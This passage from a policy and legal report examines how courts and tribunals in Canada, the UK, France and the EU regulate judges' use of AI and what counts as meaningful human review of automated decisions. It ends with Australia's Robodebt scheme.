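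CEPEJ would also hold the state responsible for any damage that generative AI causes in the justice system. Under the Quebec guidelines, the judge is entirely responsible and cannot blame the tool. The two approaches are compatible, but only CEPEJ's gives the people who buy the software a reason to worry about its mistakes.

### Encouragement in England and Wales

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary of England and Wales has a more favourable view of AI. Sir Colin Birss, its lead judge for AI, issued its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* in October 2026. Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, quotes the incoming Master of the Rolls, one of the country's most senior judges, on AI's "potentially transformative implications for justice".

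Scottish Legal News' *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI* (2026) summarises the limits on judges' use of AI. AI may not determine the outcome of a case or displace the judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. The responsible judge must review, verify and approve any AI-generated material. Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK and have web access switched off. A steering group examines new tools and uses before they can go ahead.

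Within those limits, the judiciary has piloted AI for summarising and transcribing material, removing confidential details, building chronologies and analysing documents. The pilots also examined how reliable the output was and how much human checking it needed. A tribunal would need to know both before letting members rely on a summary of the evidence.

After finishing a judgment, Birss uploads it to the judiciary's secure chatbot to check for inconsistencies and unclear passages, according to Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* (2026). He hinted that having AI write rulings from scratch would go too far. New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026) reports that Birss has also described how judges use AI to suggest changes that would anonymize a finished judgment.

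The joint guidelines advise Quebec judges against giving draft judgments to an AI tool, so a judge who followed them would not do what Birss does. The French charter would forbid it with an outside service. Yet checking a finished ruling is among the safer uses of AI, since the judge has already decided and written the reasons. Much of the disagreement is about confidentiality. England's judges have a secure tool, while the Quebec guidelines repeatedly cite the lack of one. For now, that lack keeps most Quebec case files away from AI. If Quebec's courts get a secure tool, they will have to decide whether AI should summarise evidence at all.

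The Administrative Justice Council, an advisory body chaired by the UK's Senior President of Tribunals, wants tribunals to move faster. It called for AI to be the next phase of a £1.3 billion court and tribunal reform programme that ended in March 2025, according to Legal Futures' *Introducing AI "should be next phase of tribunal reform"*. The Council suggests using AI to sort incoming cases, estimate hearing lengths, and highlight key issues and inconsistencies in long bundles of evidence. It also proposes tools that point judges to relevant precedents in "routine, low-risk matters".

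The Council expects AI to save judges reading time while ensuring that they do not overlook critical information. The experiments on human review give little support for the expectation that judges won't overlook anything critical, since people are worst at noticing what a machine has left out. Routine cases are also not always low-risk. In a claim for unpaid rent, one of the most routine kinds of tribunal case, the tenant may lose her home.

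### The rules compared

The table leaves out texts that contain only a sentence or two on members' use.

| Rules | Who they cover | Permitted AI use | What members must tell parties | How anyone checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tribunals Ontario | Members; staff may use Copilot | None | Not addressed | No published check |
| Canadian Human Rights Tribunal | Members | Unclear, except that writing decisions and analysing evidence are ruled out | Not addressed | No published check |
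| Ontario Land Tribunal | Members | Unclear, except that making decisions and analysing evidence are ruled out | Not addressed | No published check |
| Social Security Tribunal of Canada | Members and staff | Captions, proofreading, translation, informal transcripts | Nothing in each case; the tribunal publishes a list of uses | The tribunal reviews new uses |
| Canada Agricultural Review Tribunal | Members | Editing and translating decisions | Not addressed | No published check |
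| Veterans Review and Appeal Board | Members and staff | Finding documents, summaries, research, editing | Not addressed | Users verify output from approved tools |
| Quebec courts | Judges | Chronologies, descriptive summaries, searches within a document | Not addressed | Optional self-assessment |
| Conseil d'État | Judges and all staff | Research and work on public documents | Nothing about rulings; a notice on any AI-assisted administrative letters | Users verify output |
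| CEPEJ | Advice to court authorities and legal professionals | Summaries and routine drafting, with strict conditions for help with facts and law | Which parts of a ruling AI assisted | Continuous monitoring by courts |
| Courts and Tribunals Judiciary | Judges and tribunal members | Approved tools for supporting tasks | No general duty | A steering group approves tools; judges verify output |

None of the Canadian, French or English rules describes anyone reviewing how individual members use AI. England's steering group examines the tools, and the judge who asked for the output is responsible for verifying it.

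### Whether a ban can be enforced

Tribunals Ontario could remove Copilot from its members' accounts and monitor their work computers, but it could not see what a member types into a phone at home. More than half of its adjudicators are part-time, and many presumably have other jobs and use other computers.

A ban on "any AI tools" is hard to obey, even for members who want to. Search engines display AI-written answers above the results, and word processors suggest how to finish a sentence. A member who reads an AI-written answer while looking up a furnace part has arguably broken the rule by accident. If members break a rule daily without meaning to, they may stop taking it seriously when it matters. The rule at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal is more workable because it excludes AI from legal work but not from every administrative task.

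A column in Slaw argues that a ban will drive some members to use AI secretly as long as tribunals still expect them to write convincing decisions quickly. They would probably turn to free chatbots, which may be more dangerous than specialised legal tools that an employer could supply. The column compares this to Prohibition, when people drank lethal homemade alcohol.

There is some evidence that adjudicators want to use AI. The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project Summary of Results* (2026) reports that by 2024 several of the court's judges were already using AI on their own, without oversight. This does not show that tribunal members would defy a clear ban, and nobody has published a count of those who do.

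Even a ban that nobody can fully enforce has some value. Conscientious members know clearly what is prohibited, and the tribunal has grounds to discipline a member who is caught. A ban also makes it difficult for managers to set a workload that members can meet only with AI drafts. Tribunals Ontario would keep these benefits if it allowed proofreading with AI, and it would then have a rule that members could follow.

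### What a ban costs the parties

A ban on AI drafting harms the parties most where writing causes the delay. Slaw gives the example of *Todd v. City of Ottawa*, a Canadian Human Rights Tribunal case about a bus driver who lost his job in 2014. The tribunal held the last oral hearing on 18 January 2024 and took 15 months to release a ruling that settled only a procedural motion. Nobody outside the tribunal knows how much of that time went into writing, since a case may also sit untouched while the member hears others. In 2023, parties there waited an average of 200 days for the tribunal to assign an adjudicator, a wait that faster drafting would shorten only indirectly.

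At Ontario's Landlord and Tenant Board, writing orders causes much less of the delay. If AI let members issue every order instantly, a landlord owed $1,800 a month would save at most about $1,200 in a case that met the Board's 20-day target. Members who spent less time writing could also hear more cases, which might shorten the nine-week wait for a hearing.

The Board has also cut delays without officially giving its members AI. Its active caseload fell by 35% between December 2023 and December 2025, even though landlords and tenants filed about 87,600 applications in 2024, a record. This shows that a tribunal can reduce a backlog in other ways, though AI might have reduced it further.

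The same ban applies at the Human Rights Tribunal of Ontario, where only 54% of cases are within the 18-month target. Its members probably write longer reasons than members who deal with unpaid rent, so a drafting tool might save them more time. A single rule for 12 tribunals cannot account for that difference. Ontario's Workplace Safety and Insurance Appeals Tribunal, which is outside the group, planned to introduce Copilot across the organisation in 2025, according to a reader's comment on the Slaw column that quotes the plan. The quoted guidelines include documenting and citing Copilot's use.

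### Whether "assistance" stays assistance

Permission to use AI only for assistance can expand gradually. A member might first ask AI to check a finished order, then to write the background section, then to suggest wording for the findings, and finally to draft the whole order for the member to correct. The member can describe every step as assistance, and none of the published rules has a test for when AI has "displaced" the member's reasoning.

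In a 98-day pilot, Quebec's Superior Court gave 22 volunteer judges access to nine specialised chatbots. The judges soon found uses that the court had not planned, such as transcribing handwritten notes and generating summary tables with references. These uses were fairly harmless, and the court learned of them because the judges met every week to compare experiences. A tribunal member working alone would have no such occasion to mention a new use.

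Technical limits can help. The Quebec chatbots refused to write judicial texts and could not open case files or browse the web. But halfway through the pilot, an update to Microsoft's platform changed how they behaved, and the team had to retest everything. A tribunal that relies on a chatbot to refuse certain requests has to keep checking that it still refuses them.

Of the 19 judges who answered the final survey, 89% wanted to keep using the AI tools and 84% felt that their professional autonomy was intact. None reported that AI had influenced a decision, but this is weak evidence that it had no influence, because people often do not notice such influence and the judges had volunteered. Judges who lost access partway through were markedly less positive about the experience, which suggests that a tribunal may find it harder to withdraw a tool than to introduce one.

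Workload can undermine the limit however it is worded. In the invented timings used earlier, a member took 70 minutes to read a file and write an order alone, and 45 minutes with a drafting tool and light editing. At that pace, a member can finish six orders in a seven-hour day without the tool and nine with it. If the tribunal starts to schedule nine, a member who prefers to write alone needs ten and a half hours. The policy may still describe the tool as optional, but in practice members can no longer refuse it, and they have no spare time to check the drafts carefully.

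The Conseil d'État's charter commits the French courts to "reversibility", which means keeping the ability to do every task without AI. A landlord-tenant tribunal that made the same commitment would need a schedule its members could meet without AI. It would give up some of the speed AI offers, but its members could use the time AI saves to read files.

A limit on when members may consult AI would be easier to apply than one that depends on the word "assistance". The Conseil d'État advises staff to think about a question before they consult AI, to guard against anchoring. The Quebec guidelines include a self-assessment form on which judges indicate whether they first analysed the case themselves and kept a record of that analysis. The form is optional, and judges do not have to show it to anyone. If a tribunal made that record compulsory, the member in the eviction case would have to write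 down a view on the furnace before seeing a draft that did not mention it.

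## What the law counts as meaningful human involvement

A tribunal can rewrite its own AI policy, but it must follow legislation, which takes two main approaches. Data protection laws give people rights when a decision is solely automated, but not when a person plays a real part in it. Laws on high-risk systems impose duties based on what a tool does, even if a person always makes the final decision.

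An extreme example helps to compare the legal tests of meaningful human involvement. At two o'clock, a tribunal member opens a queue of 40 eviction cases. An AI tool has processed each file, recommended eviction and drafted the order. The member may edit or reject any draft, but signs all 40 unchanged by three o'clock, an average of 90 seconds each. Reading the files at half an hour each would have taken 20 hours.

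Suppose that 5% of the tool's drafts contain a serious error and that the errors are unrelated. The 40 drafts then contain two on average, and the chance that all of them are sound is:

0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13

There is an 87% chance that the member signed at least one seriously flawed order. Whether this also broke the law depends on the country and on how much weight its law gives a signature.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

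The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how organisations handle personal information. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them, as an eviction order does, or similarly significant effects.

*Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists three exceptions to the right. An organisation may automate a decision if the person expressly consents, if a contract makes it necessary, or if EU or national law authorises it. It must then protect the person's interests, for example by letting them ask for a human to step in. A tribunal could realistically use only the exception for legal authority, since few tenants would consent to an automated decision about their eviction.

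Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a decision can be based "solely" on automated processing, and so fall under Article 22, even if a person approved it. To count as human involvement, the review must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Otherwise, any organisation could avoid Article 22 by paying someone to click "approve". The member who signed 40 orders had the authority and perhaps the competence, but hardly reviewed anything.

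The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that an early compromise among the member states appeared to drop these changes. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the states agreed on a negotiating position in October 2026, but the European Parliament still had to settle its own before talks could start. The original wording of Article 22 therefore still applies in December 2026.

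### When a score is the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made Article 22 harder to avoid in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the *SCHUFA* case. A bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it her credit score. When she asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the details secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision.

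This would have left her with little protection, because the bank, not the agency, had refused the loan, and only the agency knew how the score worked. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's concern that treating the score as merely preparatory would risk "circumventing Article 22". A low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

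The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract, according to the wording quoted by Michalsons, a South African law firm. It sent the case back to a court in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law authorised the scoring.

By analogy with *SCHUFA*, an AI recommendation could count as the decision in an eviction case if members almost always follow it. The member's signature would then not take the case outside Article 22, because the decision would already have been made. This extension is reasonable but not certain. The judgment concerned two companies and a contract, whereas a tribunal both runs the tool and issues the order, so it can be held accountable for both. The member also has a legal duty to consider each tenant's circumstances, while a bank may largely choose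 its own lending policy.

It is also difficult to infer how much a member relies on the tool from how often they agree with it. Suppose the tool recommends the right result in 95% of rent cases. A perfectly careful member would follow it 95% of the time, and one who never opened a file would follow it 100% of the time. In a batch of 40 cases, that is an average difference of only two orders, and the careful member would find nothing to change in about one batch in eight.

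The GDPR applies to courts and tribunals, but data protection authorities cannot supervise courts acting judicially, because a regulator who could demand a judge's working papers could pressure the judge. National law can also restrict some rights to protect court proceedings. A tenant would probably have to raise Article 22 in an appeal, or with a supervisory body inside the court system if the country has one.

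### The United Kingdom's test

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK version with four new articles, 22A to 22D. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from a general ban with exceptions to general permission with safeguards.

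The new UK law defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". This test focuses more on what members do than the EU's wording does, but failing it has milder consequences. An organisation may usually automate a significant decision if it informs the person and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

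The rules are stricter for sensitive information, such as health data. The organisation needs either the person's explicit consent, or both a substantial public interest and a contract or law that requires or permits the decision. In the invented eviction case, the tenant's message about her coughing baby contains health information, so a tool that considered it would trigger the stricter rules. A tool that ignored the message might not, even though that would be worse for her.

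The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, explains the test in draft guidance of 31 March 2026. Under ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a human reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
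- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision about a person. If a manager carefully checks only four of the 40 orders, the other 36 have not been reviewed, which is why the ICO rejects occasional spot checks. The review must also happen before the organisation applies the decision. A review after the sheriff has changed the locks would not count, and neither would a programmer's work designing the tool.

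In one of the ICO's examples, an employer's clocking-in system shows that a worker is often late. A manager reviews the attendance data and decides to issue a warning, which the ICO counts as meaningful involvement. That review could be quick, because the data is a few dates and times. An eviction takes longer to review because the tribunal member must also consider the reasons for the missed payments and the condition of the home.

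A poor review could satisfy the criterion about data. If the AI tool based its recommendation only on the rent ledger, a member could check the ledger, confirm the arrears and claim to have considered the data "on which the decision was based" without noticing the broken furnace. The word "relevant" supports a stricter reading, under which the member must also consider evidence that the tool ignored. The final guidance would be more useful to tribunals if it expressly adopted that reading.

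It is less clear how the test applies when a tool only summarises. ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) gives the example of summarising a meeting with generative AI, which usually falls outside the rules because it is unlikely to affect anyone significantly. A summary of a tenant's evidence can have a much larger effect. If it omits her defence and the member reads nothing else, the member has effectively left part of the decision to the tool.

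The guidance may change. In *AI and recruitment*, the London law firm Edwin Coe expected the final version later in 2026, followed by a statutory code of practice. The government can also define "meaningful" involvement by regulation, as Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* notes. More precise rules might help, since the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply the concept inconsistently.

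The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 exempts a tribunal acting judicially from several data protection duties, including the duty to give people copies of their data, but not from the rules on automated decisions. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, cannot supervise tribunals' judicial work. A tenant could argue that a tribunal had breached the rules, but could not ask the ICO to inspect the member's records.

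### Notice and comment in Quebec

Since September 2023, Quebec's law on access to documents and personal information has required a public body to tell a person when it has used their personal information to make a decision based "exclusively" on automated processing. The body must do so no later than when it announces the decision. If the person asks, it must also tell them what information it used, what the main factors behind the decision were, and that they have the right to have the information corrected.

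The person must then have a chance to submit comments to an employee who can review the decision. A tenant could learn that the tool had counted six missed payments and nothing else, and could send her photographs of the furnace to someone with the power to act on them. But the law does not require advance notice, so she might have to challenge an order already in effect.

The law does not apply to Quebec's courts. It appears to apply to administrative tribunals such as the Tribunal administratif du logement, which decides the province's rental disputes, since it contains separate provisions for public bodies that exercise adjudicative functions. However, the review it requires is poorly suited to a tribunal. A supervisor in a government office can correct a clerk's decision, but a tribunal's employee normally cannot overturn a member's ruling, so the tribunal would have to direct the tenant's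 comments to another member.

"Exclusively" is also a hard condition to meet. If a member signs an order after 90 seconds, the tribunal could argue that this is enough involvement to avoid the duty. A court that followed the reasoning in *SCHUFA* would probably reject that argument, but CJEU rulings do not bind Quebec's courts. The UK's definition would more easily cover such a decision.

### High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

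The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, avoids the dispute about signatures by regulating the tool. One of its high-risk categories covers AI that helps a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts of a case. It also covers similar tools for alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration.

Whether a tool is classified as high-risk depends on its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that human involvement has "no effect" on that purpose, so a developer cannot avoid the classification just by requiring a person to approve the output. The tool used for the 40 orders would be high-risk even if every member spent an hour reading each file.

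It is harder to say whether a landlord-tenant tribunal is a "judicial authority". The Commission accepts that some member states have special tribunals that qualify, but it excludes "quasi-adjudicative bodies", such as a competition authority acting as an administrative body. To tell them apart, it refers to CJEU case law on whether a body is established by law, permanent and independent, whether parties must use it, and whether it hears both sides and applies rules of law.

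A body like Ontario's Landlord and Tenant Board would meet most of these criteria, though its members' short terms could raise doubts about its independence. If it failed the test, it might still count as a provider of alternative dispute resolution, provided its rulings have legal effects. The Netherlands' Huurcommissie, which settles disputes about rent and maintenance but does not order evictions, could qualify because its rulings bind the parties unless one of them goes to court. In most EU countries, ordinary courts decide evictions, so the question would not arise.

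The high-risk category does not cover AI that the parties use. If a landlord's agent generates a misleading argument with a chatbot and the judge copies it, the agent's chatbot is still outside the high-risk rules. A member's use of a general chatbot is hard to classify, because its developer may not have intended it for judging. But under the Act, an organisation that gives a general tool a new high-risk purpose can take on the developer's duties. A tribunal that set up a chatbot to draft its orders should expect to take on those duties.

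### Exceptions for preparatory work

A tool in a listed category can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it does not materially influence the decision. The Act gives four grounds: the tool performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has finished, detects departures from past decisions without replacing human judgment, or does preparatory work for an assessment. None applies if the tool profiles people, for example by predicting from a tenant's history whether she will keep up with her rent.

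The Commission's examples cover most of the tools that a tribunal might use:

| What the tool does | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Transcribes a hearing | Outside the category |
| Builds a chronology and searches the evidence | Outside the category |
| Sorts incoming claims by type | Exempt |
| Proofreads a judge's finished ruling | Exempt, if covered at all |
| Lists facts that a finished draft does not address | Exempt, if it does not suggest how to resolve them |
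| Selects precedents by analysing the facts of the case | High-risk |
| Drafts a judgment's reasons or a small-claims decision | High-risk |

A tool that makes a specific recommendation can never count as preparatory because, in the Commission's view, it plays a "decisive role" in the assessment. Developers also cannot avoid the rules by splitting a tool into parts that look harmless. If one program extracts the facts, another finds similar cases and a third suggests text for the ruling, the Commission would assess them together.

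The Commission sensibly applies lighter rules to tools that list what a finished draft omits than to tools that write the order. This gives tribunals a legal as well as a practical reason to buy checking tools before drafting tools.

The draft is less convincing about chronologies and transcripts. A chronology that leaves out the furnace, or a transcript that drops a "not", could change the result. The Commission accepts that inaccurate transcripts may affect fundamental rights, but still treats transcription as a technical task. This keeps routine software out of heavy regulation, but relies on other safeguards to deal with these errors.

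Whether a summary is high-risk seems to depend on how it is used. The Commission says its view of transcription could change if AI also summarised the transcript or selected the key arguments. A summary that a judge relies on when deciding would therefore probably be high-risk, while a public database may offer summaries of past rulings under the exception for narrow tasks. The guidelines are still a draft, and even the final version will not be binding. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledge that only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

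### What human oversight requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

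These articles regulate the conditions for review more than the review itself. Even if a drafting tool displays a warning about automation bias, links every sentence to the file and has a large "reject" button, a member could still sign 40 orders in an hour, and the tribunal could argue that it had done everything the Act requires.

The best answer to that argument rests on the word "support". A tribunal that allows members only 90 seconds per order has not given them the support they need, however good the software and training are. On this reading, the Act places responsibility on the managers who set the workload, which partly answers Green's objection that oversight rules shift blame to front-line staff. No court has yet ruled on whether "support" includes time.

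Under the Act, an organisation must also tell people when it uses a listed high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. Anyone harmed by such a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The greatest practical advantage of regulating the tool is that the tenant would not need to prove that the member had failed to review the draft, whereas under Article 22 she would.

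None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the category that includes judicial tools, as National Law Review reports. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives the same date. Tools already in use may have longer, because the Act as first adopted gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring their existing systems into line.

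Until then, a European court that uses AI to draft rulings has to rely on the GDPR, national law and its own rules. A 2025 amendment to the EU directive on out-of-court consumer disputes will give parties in some of these disputes notice of automated decision-making and a right to human review, even when the software is too simple to count as AI.

### Canada's federal directive

Canada's federal government regulates its own systems through the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee, first issued in 2019. The directive covers technology that "assists or replaces" the judgment of human decision-makers, so a department can't avoid it by having an official approve each recommendation.

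Before using a system, the department completes a questionnaire called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The answers place the system at one of four levels, based on its likely effects on people's rights, health and economic interests, among other things:

| Level | Likely effects | Human role |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | The system may decide alone |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | The system may decide alone |
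| III | High, lasting and hard to reverse | A person must make the final decision |
| IV | Very high, irreversible and permanent | A person must make the final decision |

Wrongful evictions would belong at level III or higher, since a family that loses its home may be unable to get it back even if a court later cancels the order. Higher levels also have stricter requirements for outside review, staff training and explanations. The department must publish the results of its assessment, so researchers can see what a system is for before anyone complains about it.

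The directive's requirement for a final human decision is less precise than the ICO's criteria. The member who signed 40 orders could claim to have made 40 final decisions. That claim is weak because the directive also requires human involvement during the process, but it does not specify how much of a file a person has to read. A department that wanted to follow the directive's purpose would need to set its own minimum.

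The directive applies to bodies that count as departments under federal financial legislation, including some tribunals. The Immigration and Refugee Board, which decides refugee claims, is on the statutory list. Other federal tribunals are not listed themselves but depend on the Administrative Tribunals Support Service, which is listed. The directive would therefore apply more clearly to the tools the Service supplies than to how tribunal members use them. It does not apply to provincial bodies such as the Landlord and Tenant Board.

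The directive also has less legal force than a statute. A refugee claimant could cite a breach to argue that the process was unfair or unreasonable, but the directive does not itself create a right to have the ruling set aside.

### Ontario's statute and directive

Ontario has both a statute and a directive on AI in the public sector. The Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024 provides for duties on public bodies to tell the public about their AI systems, manage the risks and have a person oversee the systems' use. Much of the detail depends on regulations, including which bodies must comply and in what circumstances.

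Ontario brought the first parts of the Act into force in January 2025 but left the AI provisions for later. The Act's definition of a public body is broad enough to include the Landlord and Tenant Board, which is subject to the province's freedom of information law. But this does not help a tenant until the AI provisions are in force and a regulation applies them to the Board. Even then, a duty to have someone oversee an AI system would not necessarily require a member to review each order.

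The province's Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Directive has applied since December 2024 to ministries and provincial agencies, which include adjudicative tribunals. It requires them to assess and manage the risks of AI and to be open about using it. Unlike the federal directive, it does not sort systems into levels with a specific human role for each.

Applying a government directive to a tribunal raises a question of independence. The government may set rules for buying computers and require the Board to assess the security of its software, but it may not tell a member how to weigh a tenant's evidence. A rule that members must read the evidence before signing a decision would be easier to defend if it came from the legislature or the tribunal itself, and it would only restate existing law on delegation and fairness. For now, the ban on AI tools for adjudicators restricts Ontario's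 members much more than either the statute or the directive does.

### The 40 orders under each law

Suppose that each place has a tribunal like the Landlord and Tenant Board, and that its member signs the 40 orders:

| Law | How it would probably treat the orders | What the tenant could obtain |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated, if courts extend *SCHUFA*; unlawful unless legislation authorises it | A challenge to the order, or human intervention where the law allows automation |
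| UK GDPR | Solely automated; permitted only with safeguards | Information, a chance to comment, human intervention and a way to contest the order |
| Quebec's access law | Uncertain, because a person signed | If the law applies: notice, the main factors, and a chance to comment |
| EU AI Act | Produced with a high-risk tool, however long the member spent | From December 2027: notice and an explanation of the AI's role |
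| Canada's federal directive | Contrary to its purpose, though arguably not its wording | An explanation, but no direct right to a new decision |
| Ontario's directive | No specific test of the member's review | General information about the tribunal's use of AI |

The pace is strong evidence, but it would mean something different if the member had already decided the cases. Suppose the member heard 40 undisputed rent cases over four days, read each ledger, considered whether to postpone the eviction and wrote down a result. The tool then turned those notes into orders. Checking each order against the notes might take only 90 seconds, and the member would easily pass the UK test. The AI Act could still treat the tool as high-risk if its purpose was to draft reasons.

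Spending more time on each order would not necessarily help the tribunal. A member who spent ten minutes correcting the grammar of each order would have no more influence on the results. Rejecting a few drafts would not be enough either, at least under the UK guidance, which applies the test to each person separately.

A tenant would also have to find out what happened. Her order looks like any other, and only the tribunal's computer system records that the member signed 39 more in the same hour. Data protection law normally requires an organisation to demonstrate that it complies, and the ICO recommends keeping a record of how a human took part. But courts usually presume that a decision-maker did the job properly, as the Supreme Court of Canada did in *Cojocaru*.

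These two starting points conflict when a tribunal acts judicially. The regulator that would normally demand the record has no power to do so, and the tribunal can claim deliberative secrecy if the tenant asks for it. A court could reconcile the two starting points by ordering the tribunal to disclose only the times at which the member opened and signed each file. Those times would reveal nothing about the member's reasoning, but 40 signatures in an hour would justify asking for an explanation.

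Even a successful challenge might not get the tenant a better review. The UK's safeguards entitle her to human intervention, but the tribunal could provide this by sending her file to a second member with the same AI draft and the same 90 seconds. To satisfy the ICO's criteria, that member would need enough time to read the file and the power to cancel the order before the sheriff enforces it. Some Australian laws treat a computer's output as the decision of the responsible official, which rules out any argument about who decided.

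## When the decision under appeal was made by a machine

Some government offices let computers make decisions, which people can often appeal to a tribunal. The member who hears the appeal may be the first person to consider the case. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly claimed welfare debts from about 433,000 people, shows that tribunal review can fail even when members use no AI and get the law right.

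### How averaging created false debts

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings to the Department of Human Services, while employers reported a total to the tax office, often for the whole year. The department had long compared the two figures. Each year its staff investigated about 20,000 of the most suspicious discrepancies by checking the file, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, asking the employer for detailed pay records.

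The Robodebt scheme replaced most of this work from 2015, according to an overview by the Royal Commission that investigated it, which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The department planned to examine 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, or about 289,000 per year, with as little staff involvement as possible. If a recipient did not explain a discrepancy online, the software averaged the employer's figure over the fortnights in the period and treated the average as the person's income for each fortnight.

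Suppose a casual worker earns $1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses the job, and receives benefits for the other 13. She reports everything correctly. Her employer reports $13,000 for the year, and the software calculates:

$13,000 / 26 = $500 a fortnight

Suppose also that her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100 a fortnight. The software concludes that the department overpaid her in all 13 fortnights on benefits:

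($500 − $100) × 0.5 × 13 = $2,600

A 10% penalty, which the scheme routinely added, raises the debt to $2,860. But she earned nothing in those fortnights and owes nothing. The calculation would have been right only if she had earned the same amount every fortnight, but many welfare recipients have casual or intermittent work.

Recipients had to prove the software wrong, sometimes about earnings from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. The department left the compliance team's phone number off its letters to force people to respond online. It also wrote to former recipients at old addresses. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. According to the Commission's report, as excerpted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, this implied that 60% of the planned reviews would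 produce debts that were probably inaccurate.

Some staff still worked on the scheme, but a whistleblower said they were not allowed to check the software's results against evidence that recipients or employers had already provided. They therefore could not meaningfully review those results.

### Why the tribunal's rulings did not stop the scheme

A recipient who lost an internal review could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal for merits review. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) explains that a tribunal member took the place of the original decision-maker and made a fresh decision, using any new evidence. In the example, the member could see from the worker's bank statements that she had no wages while on benefits, and cancel the debt without knowing anything about the software.

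In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor and long-serving tribunal member, ruled that raising debts by averaging was unlawful, and he ruled the same way in four more cases that year. The Robodebt Royal Commission found 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied that an averaged debt was accurate, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. A ministerial transcript, the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, gives the number as 424. In another 114 cases the tribunal accepted averaging, but the Commission found that those rulings had not considered the relevant law.

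The department did not appeal Carney's rulings or similar ones that followed. Each ruling bound it only in that case, so it kept using averaging for everyone else. The tribunal's first tier heard these cases in private and did not publish its decisions, but an appeal to the second tier would have made them public. By not appealing, the government avoided a public defeat, and other recipients did not learn that people with the same kind of debt were winning.

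The manager of the department's appeals branch told the Commission that she had not read the key ruling. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that she said her branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 tribunal decisions a year. That is about 33 decisions per person, but the branch would have needed only a few lawyers to pick out the important ones. The Commission found that the department had no system for identifying them.

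Some officials already knew about the legal doubts, so better reading would not have solved the whole problem. Government lawyers had raised them in 2014, before the scheme began. In August 2018 an outside law firm's draft advice also concluded that averaging was not permitted, but officials neither had it finalised nor acted on it. The Commission found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

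Carney learned in September 2017 that the government would not renew his appointment, after almost 40 years of service. The Commissioner found too little evidence to infer that this was an attempt to prevent scrutiny. Even so, such timing could make other members on fixed terms nervous about ruling against the government.

The scheme continued until November 2019, more than two and a half years after Carney's first ruling. A class action then produced the remedy that individual appeals had not. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement and declared debts invalid if the government had relied solely on averaged tax data, with no evidence that the person's earnings were steady. By then the government had claimed at least $1.763 billion and collected about $751 million from some 381,000 people.

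### How few people appealed

There appears to be no published figure for how many people never appealed, but they must have been the great majority. The 431 and 114 rulings total 545, or about one for every 800 people affected. Early in the scheme, 106 people had applied to the tribunal about the online system's decisions in the financial year up to 28 February 2017, according to department figures cited in a news report in the AI Incident Database. Some people may have succeeded in an internal review instead, and the Commission's counts may be incomplete. But if those counts are roughly right, more than 99% of those affected never received a tribunal ruling on averaging.

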